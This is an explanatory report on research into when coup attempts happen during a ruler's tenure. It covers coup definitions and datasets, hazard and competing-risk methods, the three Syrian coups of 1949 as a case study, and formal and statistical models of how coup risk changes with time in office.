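# Leader tenure, succession uncertainty and the timing of coup attempts

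## What counts as a coup and how its timing is measured

A coup d'état is an attempt by soldiers or other people inside a state to remove its ruler illegally. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, reports that scholars have proposed nearly a hundred variables to explain coups without settling on a standard model. Plotters may act soon after a ruler takes office or years later. They may also wait for an event such as an illness, a death, the choice of a successor or a disputed election. To test whether coups are more likely at any of these moments, researchers need a rule for what counts as a coup and a way to compare moments that not all rulers reach.

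Much of the danger to a dictator comes from insiders in his own regime. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016) summarises the political scientist Milan Svolik's data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of them lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, or more than four in ten of all the dictators. Zhu cites a lower estimate by Frantz and Stein, in which coups account for nearly a third of leadership exits in autocracies and regular transitions for just over a fifth. The estimates probably differ because they are based on different lists of leaders and different rules for classifying exits.

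### Coup attempts and the events that resemble them

International law does not definitively define a coup, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy. Researchers have therefore had to supply a definition, and many now use the one in Powell and Thyne (2011), *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive, whether or not it succeeds.

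Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a coup attempt must target the chief executive. In December 1964 South Vietnamese officers dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but they left President Phan Khac Suu in place, so the episode does not count. The perpetrators must belong to the state, though not necessarily to the army. A definition restricted to soldiers would exclude the failed 1962 attempt led by Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia. Foreigners may help, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953, but they may not be the main actors. Idi Amin's fall in 1979 was not a coup because the Tanzanian army drove him out of Uganda.

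Revolts and rebel offensives are not coups because the challenge comes from outside the state. Student protests in South Korea in 1960 eventually led President Rhee to resign, but nobody in his government had tried to seize power. Whether an assassination counts depends on whether the plot came from within the state. Powell and Thyne count the killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958, which came out of a conspiracy within the state, but not the killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana in 1994, which they attribute to people outside the government. Revolts and assassinations, like coups, can cause an irregular removal, meaning a loss of office outside the established rules.

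A leader's lawful removal does not count as a coup, even when the military presses for it. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong publicly advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne treat this as legal political activity rather than a coup attempt.

In a self-coup, leaders in office illegally seize extra power or extend their term. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did so in 1992 when he dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. In Syria, Khaled el-Azm lawfully became premier in 1962 through a vote of confidence in the assembly, but then carried out a self-coup by trying to take powers that the constitution did not give him. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events of this type from their candidate list. Zhu calls them autocoups, restricts the term to attempts by leaders to extend their time in office by extra-constitutional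 means, and finds 83 between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded.

The word "overt" excludes plots and rumours. Some plots never reach the press, and governments invent or exaggerate others to justify repression. When Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot, outsiders could not tell whether they would have acted. Excluding plots makes timing harder to study, because a ruler whose police arrest conspirators early will look like one whom nobody wanted to overthrow.

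Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists, checked 1,259 alleged coups against news archives and other sources, and rejected 809 of them. In 171 of the rejected cases they found no evidence that anything had happened, in 167 there had been no overt attempt, and in 153 the event was insurgent fighting. They count a coup as successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Under this rule, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 made a failed attempt.

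### Hazard, censoring and competing risks

A ruler's tenure is the time he has been in office so far. To study how the risk of a coup changes with tenure, a researcher needs the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet. With yearly data, the hazard of a coup in a given year of tenure is the number of leaders removed by a coup in that year divided by the number still in office when the year begins. Counting coups by year of tenure without this division is misleading because fewer rulers remain at risk each year.

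The figures below are invented. One hundred leaders take office, a researcher follows each for three years, and for simplicity every coup attempt succeeds.

| Year in office | Leaders in office at the start | Fall to a coup | Leave in another way | Hazard of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 10/100 = 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 6 | 24 | 6/50 = 12% |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 3/20 = 15% |

The risk to leaders still in office rises by half over the three years, even though the number of coups falls from 10 to 6 to 3 and more than half of the 19 come in the first year. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the counts alone that leaders grow safer with time. The third-year figure is also sensitive to small changes, since one more coup among the 20 remaining leaders would raise it to 20 percent, whereas one more in the first year would barely change that year's estimate.

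The number of real dictators still in power shrinks in much the same way. McGovern reports that the median dictator in Svolik's data served three and a half years and that only about 10 percent lasted 20 years or longer. A list of coups will therefore contain few from a leader's twentieth year in power, even if the risk of a coup is high in that year.

Twelve of the invented leaders are still in office when the three years are up. Their records are censored, meaning that observation stops before a coup has happened. The researcher knows that each of them went three years without a coup but knows nothing about the fourth year. Recording them as leaders who never fall to a coup would be wrong. Dropping them would also be wrong, because it would discard 36 coup-free years of rule. Only eight leaders would then remain at the start of the third year, and the hazard for that year would rise from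 15 percent to 37.5 percent.

If one of the five leaders who left in another way in the third year died in office, he can no longer be overthrown, whereas the twelve may still face a coup. Death and coup are competing risks, meaning that whichever comes first rules out the other. A competing-risks analysis gives each way of losing office (a vote, a coup, death, removal by a foreign power) its own hazard. In the third year, the hazard of a coup is 3 in 20 and the hazard of leaving by any other route is 5 in 20.

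For the hazard of a coup in a single year, the dead leader simply drops out of the pool. The error creeps in when someone adds the years together. Coups removed 19 of the 100 leaders, so the chance of falling to one within three years was 19 percent. A researcher who treated deaths and all other exits as mere gaps in observation would instead multiply the yearly chances of escaping a coup and subtract the result from one:

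1 − (0.90 × 0.88 × 0.85) ≈ 0.33

The 33 percent figure describes a hypothetical world in which a coup is the only way to lose office. It also assumes that leaders who died or left would otherwise have faced the same coup risk as those who stayed. That assumption is hard to defend for a sick ruler, whose illness may lead to both his death and a coup.

A leader who survives a coup attempt is still at risk of another, so a study of attempts must either stop tracking each leader after the first attempt or allow several attempts per leader.

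### What the datasets contain

Most of this report's figures on coups and leaders come from five datasets, which do not all count the same thing.

| Dataset | What it contains | Years | Failed attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza | Political leaders and how each left office | At least 1945 to 2015 | No |
| Svolik's data | Dictators and how each lost power | 1946 to 2008 | No |
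| Powell and Thyne | Coup attempts against the chief executive | 1950 to August 2026 | Yes |
| Colpus | Coup attempts, with their type and perpetrators | 1946 to December 2022 | Yes |
| Cline Center | Coups, attempts and conspiracies | 1945 to early 2026 | Yes |

Archigos lists leaders and records coups only as a reason a leader left office. An earlier draft of *Leadership Transitions and Survival* treats two Archigos exit codes as coups: removal by the military and removal by other government actors, both without foreign support. These codes therefore omit attempts that leave the leader in office.

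Powell and Thyne's original list has 457 attempts in 94 states from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. They have kept the list current on the project's web page, where the latest entry is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. They have also announced that substantial revisions are coming.

The Colpus dataset, which Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, separates coups that aim to change the whole regime from those that only replace the leader. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin report in *The Rush To Personalize* that, by Colpus's count, about half of all attempts since 1946 failed. They also report that active members of the security forces took part in more than 96 percent of attempts, so the dispute over whether civilians can stage a coup affects few cases.

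The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has the broadest coverage. Its 1,161 events consist of 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies, a category that Powell and Thyne discard as unreliable.

The lists differ somewhat in which events they count as coup attempts. When Timoneda and colleagues compared failed coups in dictatorships across Colpus and the Powell–Thyne data, the two measures correlated at 0.701, where 1 would mean a perfect match. This may be partly because the datasets identify leaders differently. Powell and Thyne largely follow Archigos, which lists whoever actually holds power, while Colpus follows a slightly different list of regime leaders. In a study of timing, the choice of leader determines both whether an event counts as a coup attempt and when that leader's tenure began.

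The lists are also not independent of each other. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps another coup list, compared its list with Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added cases as a result. The Cline Center later took 47 events from Colpus in a single update. Two studies that reach the same result with different datasets have therefore tested it partly on the same cases.

Several of the older lists that Powell and Thyne merged give only the year of a coup. One records a successful coup in the Dominican Republic in 1961 without a month or day, while other sources give three different dates in that year. If a country changed rulers in the same year, a coup dated only by year could have happened in the last months of one ruler's tenure or the first weeks of the next.

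The most consequential difference is in the last column of the table. The hazard of removal by coup is a product of two quantities:

hazard of removal = hazard of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose that leaders face a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt in every year of their rule, and that half of attempts succeed against a new leader but only a fifth against an entrenched one. The annual chance of removal then falls from 5 percent to 2 percent as the leader becomes entrenched, even though attempts are just as frequent. Archigos and Svolik's data show when insiders removed a dictator, but not when they tried and failed. Estimates of how coup risk changes with tenure therefore depend on whether a study measures attempts or successful coups.

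A coup's timing relative to a succession also matters, as two episodes from 2021 in *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023) illustrate. Idriss Déby, who had ruled Chad since taking power as a rebel leader in 1990, died in battle on 19 April. The next day the military suspended the constitution and installed his son instead of the president of the national assembly, who was next in line. Colpus counts the takeover as a successful coup, but it ended no leader's tenure, because Déby was already dead and his lawful successor had not taken office. In Niger, an air force unit attacked the presidential palace on 31 March, two days before the inauguration of Mohamed Bazoum. Measured by tenure, the attempt came at the end of the outgoing president's second term, but its timing suggests that the attackers wanted to keep Bazoum out of office.

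The hazard of a coup might rise in a new ruler's first months, in the later years of a long tenure, while a ruler is ill, in the days after his death, when a successor is named or dismissed, and while a transfer of power is disputed or incomplete.

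## Syria 1949: why new rulers are exposed

Syrian officers overthrew their country's ruler three times in 1949. The first coup removed a president who had held office since 1943. The second and third removed officers who had each ruled for less than five months, and both times the coup leader was a former ally of the man he overthrew. Researchers have proposed several reasons why insiders might turn on a new ruler, and three of them can be checked against these coups.

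### Three coups in nine months

| Date | Ruler removed | Time in power | Who led the coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Shukri al-Quwatli, elected president | More than five years | Husni al-Za'im, army chief of staff |
| 14 August | Husni al-Za'im | 137 days | Sami al-Hinnawi, commander of the First Brigade |
| 19 December | Sami al-Hinnawi | 127 days | Adib Shishakli, a colonel with the First Brigade and allies in an armoured battalion |

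The army had only 5,000 men in 1946, according to Whitman's *The Awakening of the Syrian Army* (2011), a history based on Arabic newspapers and memoirs. It also had little in common with the leading politicians. It had grown out of a French colonial force that recruited mainly from rural minorities, whereas the politicians came mostly from rich Sunni Arab families in the cities. After Israel defeated the Arab armies in 1948, the army and the government blamed each other. The government cut military spending and chose an army officer as the first target of a new corruption tribunal, and President Quwatli proposed replacing the professional army with a militia. In December 1948 the army enforced martial law against violent strikes and demonstrations. Whitman argues that this taught Za'im and his fellow officers that they had more power than the civilian government.

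President Quwatli had appointed Za'im chief of staff early in the war. On 29 March 1949, Za'im gave four senior officers written instructions to read in private after midnight. Six units moved through Damascus from 2:30 a.m., seized the main government buildings and arrested Quwatli, who was ill in hospital. Three bodyguards died. Some former American officials later claimed that the CIA had organised the coup, but a British military attaché reported that Za'im had been planning one since March 1947, more than a year before he met his main American contact.

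Za'im promised in his first proclamation that the army would govern only temporarily. Within three months he had become prime minister and then won the presidency in an election in which he was the only candidate. He also took the title of marshal, which offended other officers. He angered a nationalist party with followers in the army by handing its founder, Antun Saadeh, to Lebanon, which executed him in July. Za'im then planned to send troops into the Jabal Druze, a region south of Damascus, to curb the autonomy of its Druze leaders. Hinnawi, who had helped him take power in March, thought the campaign reckless. On 14 August armed men in three armoured cars surrounded Za'im's house and captured him after a short exchange of fire. A council of officers condemned him and his prime minister, Muhsin al-Barazi, and had them executed at once.

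Hinnawi let a respected civilian, Hashim al-Atassi, form a government, and Syria held elections in November. In early December Hinnawi publicly endorsed a union with Iraq, which many officers regarded as a threat to Syrian independence. He then replaced Amin Abu Assaf, who commanded an armoured battalion near the capital and belonged to Shishakli's circle. The plotters arrested the new commander and sent armoured vehicles towards Damascus at 5:30 a.m. on 19 December. They captured Hinnawi after a brief fight.

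Accounts differ on how large a part Shishakli played. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Beginnings of Authoritarian Culture in the Arab World* credits him with commanding the forces in all three coups, but most accounts name Hinnawi as the leader of the August coup. They agree that both men took part in the March coup, and both still had access to troops months later.

The December coup also shows how coup data depend on whom a researcher counts as the leader. Shishakli left Atassi in office and ruled from behind him through a council of colonels. A researcher who treats Atassi as the chief executive will find that nobody removed him, while one who treats Hinnawi as the real ruler will record a successful coup after 127 days.

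### Will the new ruler keep his supporters?

Supporters of a new ruler do not yet know whether he will keep them. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) builds this uncertainty into selectorate theory, an account of how rulers buy support. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. A leader rewards coalition members with both public goods, which everyone enjoys, and private goods, such as money and posts, which only members receive. If he needs only a few people, private goods cost him little in total and he relies on them heavily, so a member has a lot to lose by falling out of the coalition.

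Suppose a rival asks one of these members to defect. When a leader spends an amount M on rewards, a member receives value V(M), and an outsider, who gets only the public goods, receives U(M). Membership is therefore worth V(M) − U(M). Let R be all the resources available to a ruler, M\* the amount any leader will spend in the long run, and δ (delta) the weight the member gives to the future.

To win power, the rival can offer to spend everything he will control straight away. Once he is in office, however, he may drop the people who put him there in favour of others he trusts more. If he keeps each of them with probability γC, a defector can expect:

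V(R) + δ[γC × V(M\*) + (1 − γC) × U(M\*)]

A member who stays loyal receives whatever the incumbent spends now, adjusted by a term ε (epsilon) for how well the incumbent has performed. A lost war or an unpopular decision makes ε negative. If the incumbent keeps each supporter with probability γI, loyalty is worth:

V(M) + ε + δ[γI × V(M\*) + (1 − γI) × U(M\*)]

The member stays if the second sum is at least as large as the first. Everyone receives the public goods whoever rules, so U(M\*) appears once in full on both sides and cancels. The loyalty condition that remains is:

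V(M) + ε ≥ V(R) − δ × (γI − γC) × [V(M\*) − U(M\*)]

The product subtracted on the right is the incumbent's advantage. Its factors are the weight supporters place on the future, their extra chance of staying in the coalition under the present leader, and the value of being in it. A leader with a large advantage can pay his supporters less than a rival offers and still keep them.

In the formal versions of the theory, the chance that a challenger keeps a supporter equals the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 100 people out of a possible 1,000, that chance is 0.1. A new leader has not yet settled which supporters he will keep. Suppose he offers each one a 0.3 chance of staying. His margin over the challenger is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An established leader has already removed the people he distrusted, and those who remain are nearly certain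 to keep their places, so his margin is about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

To illustrate the margin's effect with invented numbers, suppose δ is 0.8, the value of being inside is 50, and the rival's immediate offer is 60.

| | New leader | Established leader |
|---|---|---|
| Margin over the challenger | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Incumbent's advantage | 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 50 = 36 |
| Least he must provide now | 60 − 8 = 52 | 60 − 36 = 24 |
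| Worst shock he survives if he pays 55 | −3 | −31 |

The two leaders give their supporters the same rewards, but a minor blunder can bring down the new leader, while the established one can survive a disaster. The size of this gap depends on the size of the coalition. If a ruler needs half the selectorate and a place in the coalition is worth only 10, an established leader's advantage is just 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. The theory therefore predicts that dictators gain much more security from time in office than democratic leaders do. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith test the theory with data on leaders' health, since a dying leader cannot promise future rewards. They derive the weakness of new leaders from the theory, but it is not the main subject of those tests.

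Both short-lived Syrian rulers fell soon after decisions their officers disliked, as the condition would predict for leaders with little margin. Za'im's decisions included taking the marshal's title, surrendering Saadeh and launching the Druze campaign. The campaign may also have affected some officers personally. Daraj, a Lebanese news site, describes Abu Assaf and Fadlallah Abu Mansour, another participant in the early coups, as Druze. Hinnawi's decisions were the union with Iraq and the removal of Abu Assaf. The removal fits the theory most closely because it showed officers that their positions under Hinnawi were not secure.

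Abu Assaf's choice also shows a weakness in the model, in which every defector has the same poor chance of a place under the challenger. Abu Assaf already belonged to the challenger's circle and had just lost his post under the incumbent. His chance of a place was therefore close to zero under Hinnawi and probably high under Shishakli, which makes the incumbent's advantage negative. Shishakli already had the trust of the officers Hinnawi needed, so Hinnawi could hardly have made them a better offer.

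The March coup is harder to explain in these terms. Quwatli had been in office for more than five years, long enough to settle his coalition, but the army was probably not a secure part of it. His government favoured civilian notables, and its budget cuts gave officers reason to expect less in future. A ruler without the army's support may fall even if his other supporters are loyal.

The fit with the later coups is not conclusive either, because almost any grievance can be called a negative shock once a coup has happened. A fair test would need to show that an established ruler with the same army and a similar grievance would have survived.

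### Is the new ruler strong enough to survive?

In Svolik's model of power sharing, a dictator rules alongside allies and wants more power than they have agreed to give him. His allies cannot see everything he does, so they often cannot tell whether he is cheating. Their only real deterrent is the threat to overthrow him, and they sometimes carry it out because they wrongly suspect him. Each time he takes more power without provoking a rebellion, a future rebellion becomes less likely to succeed. If this happens often enough, his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat. A coup is therefore most likely before then, while his allies can still win.

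In Svolik's model, the dictator's allies are unsure what he is doing. A related argument is that potential plotters are also unsure how strong he is, and that attempting a coup is a dangerous way to find out. Suppose that half of new rulers are weak, with a 60 percent chance of falling to a coup attempt, and half are strong, with a 10 percent chance. Plotters cannot tell them apart, so they expect an attempt against any new ruler to have a 35 percent chance of success. If they are willing to act at 30 percent or more, they will attack. A ruler who survives is more likely to be strong, so the expected chance of success for a second attempt drops to about 25 percent. That is below the plotters' threshold, so they hold back, even though the ruler is no stronger than before.

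Za'im's fall fits the timing in Svolik's model. He moved quickly from chief of staff to president and marshal, and his allies removed him while they still could. But he took these powers openly, so his fellow officers did not have to guess at them. Hinnawi's endorsement of union with Iraq was just as public. Secrecy, which causes mistaken rebellions in Svolik's model, seems to have mattered little in either coup.

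There is not much evidence that the plotters were testing an unknown ruler either. Hinnawi and Shishakli had both served with Za'im and helped him seize power. They had seen in the March coup that a few units could capture Damascus before dawn, and in August three armoured cars were enough to trap the president in his home. Officers probably learned in 1949 how easy it was to stage a coup in Syria, and that knowledge would have endangered an experienced ruler as much as a new one.

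Shishakli's career follows the path to established rule more closely. According to Daraj, the air force commander Muhammad Nasser died leading a failed coup attempt against him in 1950. In 1951 a new prime minister, Maarouf al-Dawalibi, appointed a civilian as defence minister, although Shishakli had insisted on an officer. Shishakli arrested Dawalibi and forced the whole government to resign. This amounted to a self-coup, since Shishakli already held power in practice. He became president in 1953. By taking control in stages, he lasted more than four years, about eleven times as long as Za'im, until officers overthrew him in February 1954.

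### Is a safe post better than a fragile regime?

*The Dictator's Inner Circle* (Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, 2014) studies how cabinet ministers who could seize power decide whether they want it. It records the members of government in fifteen sub-Saharan African countries from 1960 to 2004 and estimates each minister's risk of dismissal while the same leader remained in power. In most of the countries, this risk rose with time in the cabinet, typically by about half between the first and fifth years. In some, it later fell. Leaders' own risk of losing office by any route instead fell from around 17 percent in the first year to about half that after ten years.

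Francois and colleagues explain the ministers' pattern with a model in which a minister needs means, motive and opportunity to stage a coup. Each year in government adds a random amount to his capacity to plot, and senior posts such as defence add more than minor ones. Once the total crosses a threshold, he has the means. The leader can observe this capacity, so he replaces ministers who have become dangerous with newcomers who have none. Dismissals therefore become more frequent as ministers gain experience.

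Coups become even rarer if the remaining ministers lose their motive to stage one. In the August 2014 version of the paper, Francois and colleagues explain that a minister's post grows more valuable as he gains experience, until he prefers keeping it to gambling on leading a new and fragile regime. They call this point a "safe date". After it, he would stay loyal even if he had the chance to stage a coup, so the leader no longer needs to dismiss him.

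In an invented example, a minister receives 10 a year and has a 90 percent chance of keeping his post each year, so the post is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 over time. As leader he would receive 40 a year but have only a 75 percent chance of surviving each year, so leadership is worth 40 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 160. If a coup has an even chance of success and failure leaves him with nothing, attempting it is worth 80, which is less than his post, so he stays loyal. A less experienced minister who receives 6 a year has a post worth only 60, so he would prefer the coup. His safe date comes when his pay reaches 8, which makes his post worth 80.

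In this example, the fragility of new regimes discourages coups because it makes seizing power less valuable. But a minister's post is also less secure under a new ruler. If the experienced minister serves a leader who may soon fall, his chance of keeping the post each year might drop from 90 to 70 percent. The post is then worth about 33, well below the 80 he can expect from a coup. Insiders are therefore most likely to attempt a coup when their present leader is nearly as insecure as they would be in his place.

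Syrian officers faced something like this choice, and the fates of Za'im and Hinnawi show how dangerous taking power was. Za'im died on the day he lost power. Hinnawi was in prison until September 1950, and a member of Barazi's family assassinated him soon after he went into exile in Lebanon. Shishakli may have reduced the danger by leaving Atassi as president and exercising power through the army, though he may simply have wanted the legitimacy of a civilian government.

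The model describes dismissal less well. It assumes that the leader removes a dangerous insider before he can act, and that the replacement starts with no capacity to plot. Hinnawi's attempt to remove Abu Assaf this way set off the coup. The model also assumes that a minister's capacity to plot resets to zero under each new regime. In Syria, the officers who had learned to work together in March kept their contacts and much of their access to troops when the ruler changed. A ruler who takes power with the help of fellow officers inherits men who already know how to stage a coup.

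The ministerial data are also limited as evidence about new rulers, because Francois and colleagues base their model's assumption that regimes are fragile early on on the historical pattern. They attribute this fragility to causes such as foreign intervention, shifting alliances or a weak power base. The August version adds that these outside threats may include coups that a leader cannot prevent, because the leader in the model always prevents the others. The model therefore helps to explain why insiders might accept or refuse a gamble, but it is not independent evidence that new rulers face more coups.

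### New rulers in an unstable country

Za'im and Hinnawi were new rulers because each had just come to power in a coup. The conditions that caused the first coup could also have caused the next two, however long the rulers had been in office. The Syrian case therefore cannot separate the effect of being new from the effect of recent instability.

Several of those conditions outlasted Quwatli. The army had lost a war and distrusted civilian politicians. Al Zghayare's *Military and Politics in Syria (1946-1963)* describes how parties had their own blocs of loyal officers and politicians used their military allies against rivals, which brought party conflicts into the army. Rihan's *Coup in Damascus* (2025) puts more weight on unsound monetary policy and disrupted trade routes than on foreign rivalries. Even the first coup is hard to attribute to a single cause, and a doctoral dissertation,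 *International relations and Syria's first military rule, 1949*, describes Za'im's reasons for acting as still open to speculation.

Instability of this kind can mislead researchers who combine data from many countries. Suppose 100 new leaders take power, half in countries where the risk of falling to a coup is always 40 percent a year and half where it is always 2 percent. In the first year, 21 of them fall. By the third year, most of the survivors are in the stable countries, and the combined risk has dropped to about 12 percent. The risk appears to decline with tenure, although no leader has become safer. Francois and colleagues estimated the hazards for ministers country by country to reduce this problem.

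The rest of Syria's history does not settle whether new rulers are more exposed to coups. Longer tenure did not protect Quwatli, who fell after more than five years, or Shishakli, who fell after more than four. After Shishakli's fall in February 1954, the country had new leaders and had just had another coup, yet no coup succeeded there for the next four years. Daraj mentions attempts with Iraqi support in the mid-1950s, which the new governments survived.

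## Does coup risk fall with time in office?

Studies of many countries are better evidence than Syria alone on whether time in office protects a leader. *A Proportional Hazard Model of Leadership Duration* (1992), by the political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, followed 2,256 leaders in 167 countries and found that the risk of losing power by any means falls the longer a leader has held it.

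That result does not show whether coup risk falls with time in office, because most leaders lose power in other ways. Of the 3,167 leaders in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2018 study, 71 percent left by regular means, such as losing an election or retiring, and only 15 percent were removed irregularly. If long-serving leaders became harder to vote out, the combined risk of losing power would fall even if coups remained as common.

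### Regular and irregular removal

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the two risks separately for 1,473 leaders, of whom 1,005 left by regular means and 186 by irregular ones. They used a Weibull model, a standard formula for a hazard that changes with time:

H(t) = p × λ × t^(p − 1)

Here t is the number of years in office and λ (lambda) sets the overall level of risk, which depends on things like the leader's age and the country's wealth. The shape parameter p determines how the risk changes. If p equals 1, the risk is the same every year. If p is below 1 the risk falls with time, and if p is above 1 it rises. When the tenth year is compared with the first, λ cancels out:

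H(10) ÷ H(1) = 10^(p − 1)

For leaders with the smallest winning coalitions, p is about 0.37 for regular removal and about 0.913 for irregular removal. The tenth-year risks, as shares of the first-year risks, are therefore:

- regular removal: 10^(−0.63) ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent
- irregular removal: 10^(−0.087) ≈ 0.82, or 82 percent

Suppose such a leader starts with a 10 percent annual risk of regular removal and a 6 percent risk of irregular removal. By the tenth year, the first has dropped to 2.3 percent and the second to 4.9 percent. His total risk has fallen from 16 percent to about 7, but almost all of the decline comes from regular removal. A study that pooled the two would find the same decline as Bienen and van de Walle and would reveal little about coups.

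The estimate for irregular removal is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for p of roughly 0.79 to 1.06, so the tenth-year risk could be anywhere from 62 to 114 percent of the first-year risk. The data are compatible with a substantial fall, no change or a slight rise, but not with a fall as steep as the one for regular removal, where the same calculation gives 21 to 27 percent.

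The nearly flat risk also applies only to regimes with the smallest coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure coalition size on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 and let p vary with it. Their coefficients imply a different pattern for rulers who depend on somewhat more people.

| Coalition size | Tenth-year risk of regular removal, as a share of first-year risk | Tenth-year risk of irregular removal, as a share of first-year risk |
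|---|---|---|
| 0 (smallest) | 23% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 47% |

At the middle of the scale, both risks fall by about half. This matters because irregular removals are common there too. They ended the rule of 46 percent of leaders in the smallest-coalition group, 26 percent in the next group and 21 percent in the middle one. The model assumes that p changes smoothly with coalition size, so its estimates for the middle groups depend partly on leaders at the two ends.

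A Weibull curve can only rise, fall or stay level over its whole length. If coup risk were low in a ruler's first two months, peaked in the fifth month and then declined, the curve would not show the peak. A value of p near 1 is therefore evidence against a large and lasting decline, but not against a brief spike.

### Coups and other irregular removals

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's irregular category includes removals by rebels and popular protest as well as by soldiers and other insiders. By Zhu's count, coups make up about two thirds (246 of 374) of the irregular exits that Archigos records between 1945 and 2015.

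Coup risk could therefore fall while the total risk of removal stays roughly steady. Suppose a new ruler faces a 4 percent annual risk of removal by coup and a 2 percent risk of removal by revolt. Ten years later, the coup risk has halved to 2 percent while the risk of revolt has grown to 3 percent. The total has fallen only from 6 percent to 5 percent, close to the decline that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate.

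Selectorate theory predicts that both coups and revolts become less dangerous the longer a leader stays in office, because supporters grow more loyal and loyal supporters are willing to suppress protests. The theory does not predict the offsetting rise in revolts, so the nearly constant total for irregular removals is a puzzle.

Even so, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023), who proposed the theory, hypothesize that coups, revolutions and removals of any kind all become less likely as tenure grows. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, expects something similar for a different reason. In his model, a dictator's allies can eventually lose the power to threaten a coup.

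*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2025) gives the fullest account of why loyalty might grow. A ruler takes power with whatever supporters he can find and learns only gradually which of them he can trust, because supporters try to seem trustworthy and he assures all of them that their places are safe. Fidel Castro, for example, replaced six of his 21 original ministers within two years of his victory in 1959.

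In the model, a share α (alpha) of the first supporters are people the ruler will want to keep. In each period he has a chance q of recognising any one of the others, whom he then replaces. A supporter who has already lasted t periods faces this chance of losing his place:

r(t) = q × (1 − α)(1 − q)^t ÷ [α + (1 − α)(1 − q)^t]

If α is 0.5 and q is 0.3, the chance is 15 percent at the start, about 4 percent after five periods and less than 1 percent after ten. The longer a supporter has survived, the more likely it is that the ruler trusts him, and the more he can expect to gain if the ruler stays in power.

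The ruler takes advantage of this by paying his supporters less, but in the model the cut is always smaller than the rise in the value of their future places. Suppose a supporter would receive 20 from replacing him. A new ruler who offers 12 now and 15 in expected future benefits can survive a disappointment worth up to 7. An established ruler who offers 10 now and 22 in expected future benefits can survive one worth up to 12.

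Melnick and colleagues test the model's predictions about rewards, using data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Between a leader's first and tenth years, total benefits fell by about 13 percent of a standard deviation, a small change compared with the differences between political systems. For coups, they refer to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2025 book, *Anticipating Instability*, and describe the support for the theory's predictions about removal and revolution as robust. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take most of their coup data from Powell and Thyne's list, which lets them separate coups from revolts.

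This does not necessarily contradict the 2018 result. The book uses a newer measure of coalition size and a different record of coups, and coup risk may have fallen while the risk of other irregular removals did not. But the favourable finding comes from the people who developed the theory, and their earlier estimate shows that the result can depend on how a study classifies removals.

### How the leader took power

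Some rulers may be well protected from the day they take office. Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, sort dictators by how they came to power. A regular entry follows the regime's own rules, as when a ruling party picks its next leader. An irregular reorganization brings in a new leader outside any established rules but leaves the old regime in place, as in a reshuffle within a junta. An irregular replacement occurs when a rebellion, uprising or major coup overthrows the whole regime by force.

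Every dictator has reason to appear strong, so his rivals learn little from parades and rigged elections. A forced replacement is a sign of strength that is harder to fake, because the new ruler's supporters have already taken serious risks for him and won. Sudduth and Bell estimate that rulers who took power through a forced replacement were three to five times less likely to lose it by force than those who entered through an irregular reorganization.

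They also rate ordinary successors as more exposed to coups, because inheriting a post is little evidence of who will defend its holder. Isabel Perón was the wife, vice president and chosen successor of Argentina's president Juan Perón. She faced several coup attempts after his death, and the last removed her less than two years after she took office.

If this is right, average first-year risk depends heavily on which kinds of leaders a dataset contains. The risk may be high after a reshuffle and low after a revolution, and a single average would describe neither well. The advantage of taking power by force also fades as alliances change, so a revolutionary leader's coup risk might start low and rise rather than peak early.

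Sudduth and Bell expect a show of strength to deter only some threats. Outsiders who would have to defeat the ruler's supporters in open conflict are likely to hold back. Assassins can avoid that conflict, and insiders can turn the ruler's own supporters against him. Seizing power may therefore do little to protect a ruler from the officers who carried out the seizure. For example, a man who had helped Za'im take power later overthrew him.

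It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from what rivals believe. A group strong enough to overturn a regime would be hard to defeat even if nobody knew its strength. We cannot use records of successful removals to distinguish rivals who decided not to act from rivals who acted and lost.

Zhu's comparison gives less support to the idea that how leaders take office matters. It covers 152 leaders installed by coups, 58 who extended their own rule through a self-coup, and a much larger group of other leaders. In a simple model, coup-installed leaders were 1.77 times as likely to be forced out as leaders in the larger group. In Zhu's preferred model, which updates economic conditions and political violence over time, the ratio dropped to 1.26 and was no longer statistically significant. The ratio for self-coup leaders was similar, at 1.22, and also not significant.

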